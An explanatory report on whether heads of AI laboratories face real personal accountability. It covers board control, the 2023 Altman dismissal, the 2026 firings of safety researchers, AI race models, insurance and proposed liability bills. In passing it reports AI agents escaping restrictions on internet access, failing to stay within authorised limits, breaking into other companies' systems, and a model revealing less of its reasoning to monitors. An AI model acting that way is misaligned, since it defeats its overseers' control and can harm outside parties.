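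## Do leaders of AI laboratories face a real threat, and which way does it push them?

California's lawsuit against OpenAI names no executive, and the reporting laws allow fines only against companies. The main personal threat to the head of an AI laboratory is therefore still dismissal, and at some laboratories nobody has the power to dismiss the head.

### Who could dismiss them?

The table shows who held this power at five leading laboratories under the arrangements they had made by early 2026.

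| Laboratory | Who can remove its chief executive | What could get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its board, whose members the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints | Staff, who helped to reverse the last attempt |
| Anthropic | Its board. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose most of the directors | A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers |
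| Google DeepMind | The management of its parent company, Alphabet | Very little, since Alphabet can replace the head of any division |
| Meta | Its board, in theory | Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controls most of the votes and can replace the directors |
| xAI | Its owner, SpaceX | Elon Musk, who runs both, controls most of SpaceX's votes |

No board can realistically dismiss Zuckerberg or Musk, so fear for their jobs shouldn't make them more cautious or more reckless. They can still lose money. A founder with $100 billion in shares loses $1 billion whenever the price falls by 1%, far more than any bonus a board could withhold. But the share price reflects only what a failure costs the company, and most of the harm might fall on other people.

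### Four days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Employees threatened to leave in large numbers, and four days later he was back with a changed board, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *From Steve Jobs to Jensen Huang*. Microsoft had been ready to hire him and his team.

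The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman and attributed it to a loss of trust. OpenAI's own summary of the review said the decision had not arisen from concerns about product safety, so the board was not punishing a safety failure. The review also found that the directors had acted hastily, without letting Altman respond. *Удар від своїх*, a Ukrainian account of the affair from 24 Канал, says they had the right to dismiss him but his conduct didn't require it.

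Still, the episode made any later threat of dismissal less believable. Three of the four directors who removed Altman soon left the board. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites the employees' threat as evidence of how easily a laboratory's staff can leave, since California doesn't enforce agreements not to join a competitor. BP's board faced no comparable risk when Hayward left, because the company's oil could not leave with him.

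Staff might not protect a chief executive who had caused an accident, though. In 2023 the board barely explained its decision, but after a serious failure employees would have more information to judge by, and some might want a new leader. KJZZ reports that in July 2026 more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development.

The AI boom probably also weakens the threat, as rising markets seemed to do for fund managers. Altman had an offer from Microsoft within days of being fired, and Lilian Weng, who led safety systems at OpenAI, left to co-found a rival laboratory.

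### Who lost a job over the 2026 incidents?

No senior OpenAI executive is publicly known to have lost a job over the incidents. Altman was still chief executive in November, when Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reported his views on human control of AI. It is less clear whether anyone lost a bonus, because private companies don't have to publish executive pay. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei was still chief executive in September, six weeks after the company disclosed its own breaches.

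Several leaders responsible for safety or ethics left OpenAI last summer, but not obviously as a punishment. The news that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving emerged on 10 July, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). That was nine days before a monitoring alert led OpenAI to discover the Hugging Face attack, although some staff had seen warning signs by then. He left after a reorganisation that combined the safety and research teams. The head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, also left later. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* warns against assuming that such departures have a common cause.

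OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the inquiry into the attack, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, one of the outside organisations that studied it.

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account. On 1 September the news site The Information published a story claiming OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for a leak and suspected the three researchers of passing secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher METR had hired to help read the agents' records. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages with him to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed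 all three.

The researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outsiders. Korbak says that communicating with METR was his job, and that the company told him he was punished for how he did it, without giving details or putting anything in writing. He believes he was really punished for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, according to The Indian Express (2026).

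Balesni says he had permission to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal to keep models' reasoning visible, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's inbox. Financial Express reports that she had received the access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and told the executive immediately when she opened a sensitive email by mistake. All three deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information.

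OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It says they violated policies more than once and that the breach of trust went beyond what they described in a public letter. Their use of the messaging app Signal wasn't approved, but it wasn't the only reason for their dismissal, and the company did not object to Wang's access in itself. OpenAI says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It has not published the details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

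OpenAI's concern about secrets is plausible. When Anthropic gave METR's staff "employee-like access" in October, it also excluded the design of its models because of the risk of leaks. But the researchers' suspicion is plausible too, and outsiders can't tell who is right without the details. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in less troublesome employees.

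### What the remaining staff might learn

If the researchers are right, OpenAI threatened to dismiss people who were passing on bad news. Staff who noticed the next problem would have a good reason to keep quiet, and executives would be less likely to hear about it or be held responsible for it.

If OpenAI is right, it had a legitimate reason to act, and honest reporting should be as safe as before. But employees know little more than the public about what the three fired researchers did wrong. They may remember that in 2024 OpenAI also dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

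Suppose an OpenAI engineer would lose $2 million in shares if the company dismissed her, and she wants to tell an outside evaluator that a monitoring tool often fails. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that she would later be dismissed for leaking, the conversation has an expected cost to her of $100,000, and she gains nothing from it. A written list of what she may discuss might reduce the chance to 0.5% and the expected cost to $10,000.

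Clear rules would therefore help under either account, and Korbak has asked for them. The researchers wrote in their letter that staff had to invent policies during the Hugging Face inquiry because nobody had faced anything like it.

Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders. He has an interest in the dispute, and nobody has published a count of internal reports before and after the dismissals. But if he is right, the fear matters a lot, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang worries that employees will be too frightened to tell these evaluators "what's really going on". *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) lists cultures of "no bad news" among the conditions that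 have preceded disasters in other industries.

### Pauses and competition

The laboratories became more cautious in some ways after the summer's incidents. In August OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September the company paused further training of its most capable models after an agent got around a restriction on internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

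OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security. These measures required much more of the company than its response to criticism in 2024. In May of that year Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on long-term risks, resigned and said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Brockman replied with a note promising to keep improving safety, but the team had already disbanded, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*.

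Laboratory leaders also appear to face competitive pressure. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety policy, which had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In July OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter.

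None of this shows how executives respond to personal blame. OpenAI's agents kept escaping, so even a chief executive with complete job security would have had good reason to pause. Lawsuits and regulators also threatened the company as a whole. Anthropic changed its policy before any of the incidents, so the change can't have been a reaction to them.

Meta's behaviour also suggests that an executive who doesn't fear dismissal can still delay a model. In September Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, although nobody could have dismissed him for releasing it.

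### The laboratory that is behind

Suppose that skipping safety tests would raise a laboratory's chance of catching up with the leader by 10 percentage points, and that catching up would be worth $1 billion to its chief executive. Skipping them would also add a 5% chance of a failure that would lose her the job. The better chance of catching up is worth $100 million to her on average, so by the reasoning in DeMarzo and colleagues' model, she skips the tests if losing the job would cost her less than $2 billion ($100 million ÷ 0.05). The head of a laboratory that is running out of money probably has less than that to lose, though the head of the leading laboratory may have more.

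Trout argues that for many AI start-ups, falling behind is a more obvious danger than a rare disaster. A start-up that misses its growth targets can lose its investors and have to close or sell itself. Some leaders also believe that whoever builds the most powerful AI first will shape the future of humanity, so they may see little value in developing it safely but finishing second.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race between teams to build AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works without causing a disaster. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

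If two teams know each other's capabilities, the stronger team wins but can afford only this much safety, up to a maximum of 1:

safety = lead in capability ÷ e

For example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. To overtake it, the rival would have to lower its own safety level to 0.2. Winning that way would be worth 0.2 to the rival, the same as letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5). If the leader were any more careful, the rival would do better to lower its safety level and win. A lead of 0.1 would halve the leader's safety level to 0.2.

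In the model, the danger can increase when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other and, more surprisingly, when they know more about each other's capabilities. Publishing test scores might therefore make a race more dangerous. Publishing safety failures is different in principle, but if a laboratory reports that its agents broke into another company, rivals also learn how capable those agents are.

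We can extend the model by punishing the winning team's leader if its AI causes a disaster. In the example, a penalty worth half as much as winning would raise the safety level from 0.4 to 0.8, but one worth a twentieth as much would raise it only to about 0.47. Leaders who think they are competing for the future of humanity may regard losing a job as closer to the smaller penalty. After the worst disasters in the model, there might also be no court left to impose a penalty.

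*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people in a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster and paid more. Participants often chose it, even in the version where the private risk could reach 90%, and falling behind encouraged unsafe choices. Participants had no company or career to lose, so the result is better evidence of how a race encourages risk-taking than of how dismissal would change that.

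*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing is likely to promote secrecy. If so, racing would also make hidden failures less likely to be discovered, which would make gambling even more attractive.

### Did customers or investors punish the laboratories?

Customers could discourage carelessness even if boards didn't. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which people may find out that a developer has ignored safety, and then nobody adopts its product. Suppose two laboratories share a market in proportion to their speed, and ignoring safety doubles a laboratory's speed. Against a careful rival, a careless laboratory gets two-thirds of the market instead of half. Leaving aside accidents and the cost of safety work, it can expect a larger share by ignoring safety if the chance of being found out is below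 25%.

This depends on customers leaving, and there is little sign that many left OpenAI. In late September Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company's annual recurring revenue was nearly $70 billion. A report in August had put it above $40 billion. Both figures are uncertain, and the increase is so fast that they may not measure the same thing.

Investors didn't seem to be deserting OpenAI either. Bloomberg reported on 29 September that the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, though it might not get that price. OpenAI may also have lost business because of the incidents, which the release of Astra in the same month and fast-growing demand for AI could have masked. But other executives who read these reports would hardly conclude that a serious failure drives customers away.

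### Harm that nobody could pay for

A company is judgment-proof if it couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause. Limited liability then gives its owners too little reason to pay for safety, as in the earlier example of the $1 billion company with a dangerous plant.

Trout concluded that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, but that paying it would probably bankrupt many AI start-ups. OpenAI and Anthropic might have survived by raising more money, provided their investors didn't panic. OpenAI was then valued at $300 billion, and its valuation has since grown so much that $20 billion looks far less threatening. A larger disaster could still exceed what any of these companies could pay.

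Trout was surprised to conclude that this wasn't the industry's main problem. He doubts that Altman or Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He thinks competition does more to make laboratories neglect rare disasters.

Trout's remedy is to make the leading laboratories insure themselves against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer that they own together. The insurer would set minimum safety standards for all of them, so no laboratory could gain an advantage by ignoring the standards. Insurance creates moral hazard of its own, so the scheme depends on how well the insurer checks the laboratories. Trout works for an AI insurance company, although he says it did not fund the research.

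Executives run out of money to pay a legal judgment long before their companies do. Apart from a few billionaires such as Musk and Zuckerberg, none could pay even a small part of $20 billion, which is one reason some politicians want to threaten them with prison.

### Should executives be personally liable?

Tsetis argues in an opinion article (*Giorgos Tsetis*, 2026) that AI executives should face personal legal consequences when they knowingly endanger the public. California congressman Ro Khanna has called for "liability or criminal sanction" for people whose AI does illegal things (*California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

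Several bills in Congress would create such penalties:

- **The AI Agent Accountability Act**, from senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by their agents. It would apply if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place.
- **The Frontier Act** would let the commerce secretary restrict a company's AI development if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains.
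- **A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar** would ban the development of superintelligence. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs*.

Murphy says his bill would force the heads of big AI companies to "develop responsibly or face prison time" (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). Hawley predicted at a hearing that companies facing liability would "pay a little bit more attention" to how they develop and train their models (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*).

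The best argument for personal liability in this industry is that it could reach leaders whom no board can dismiss. It could also deter the head of a failing laboratory, who has little stake left in the job. The New England bankers who could lose their own money took fewer bad risks, although their debts were much easier to trace to them than an AI agent's behaviour would be to a chief executive.

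Opponents argue that new rules would slow American companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson said lawmakers must not "smother American innovation" and lose the race to China, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected more regulation on similar grounds. This worry has some basis in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a law that slows only one team can let a less careful rival win. But the leading American laboratories are also racing each other, and a law that applied equally to all of them would not change which of them was ahead.

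Like the law used to convict Uber's security chief, criminal penalties that depend on what an executive knew could also reward executives for not knowing about risks. A chief executive might not order the test that would show an agent could break into other companies' systems. Hawley and Murphy's bill partly avoids this by also covering developers who didn't know but had reason to. Prosecutors could still use a laboratory's frank test results against it, as California has used OpenAI's disclosures.

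The law might also punish the wrong people. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion, prosecutors charged two supervisors on the rig and nobody in the onshore chain of command for the well. At an AI laboratory, the easiest person to convict might be the head of safety, because they wrote down the risks, even if an executive overruled their warnings without putting anything in writing.

Britain's rules for senior bankers offer a way to reduce this danger, because banks must state in advance which executive is responsible for what. If the law made an AI laboratory name the executive responsible for containing its agents, and required that person to take reasonable steps to do so, failing to ask about the risks would be no defence.
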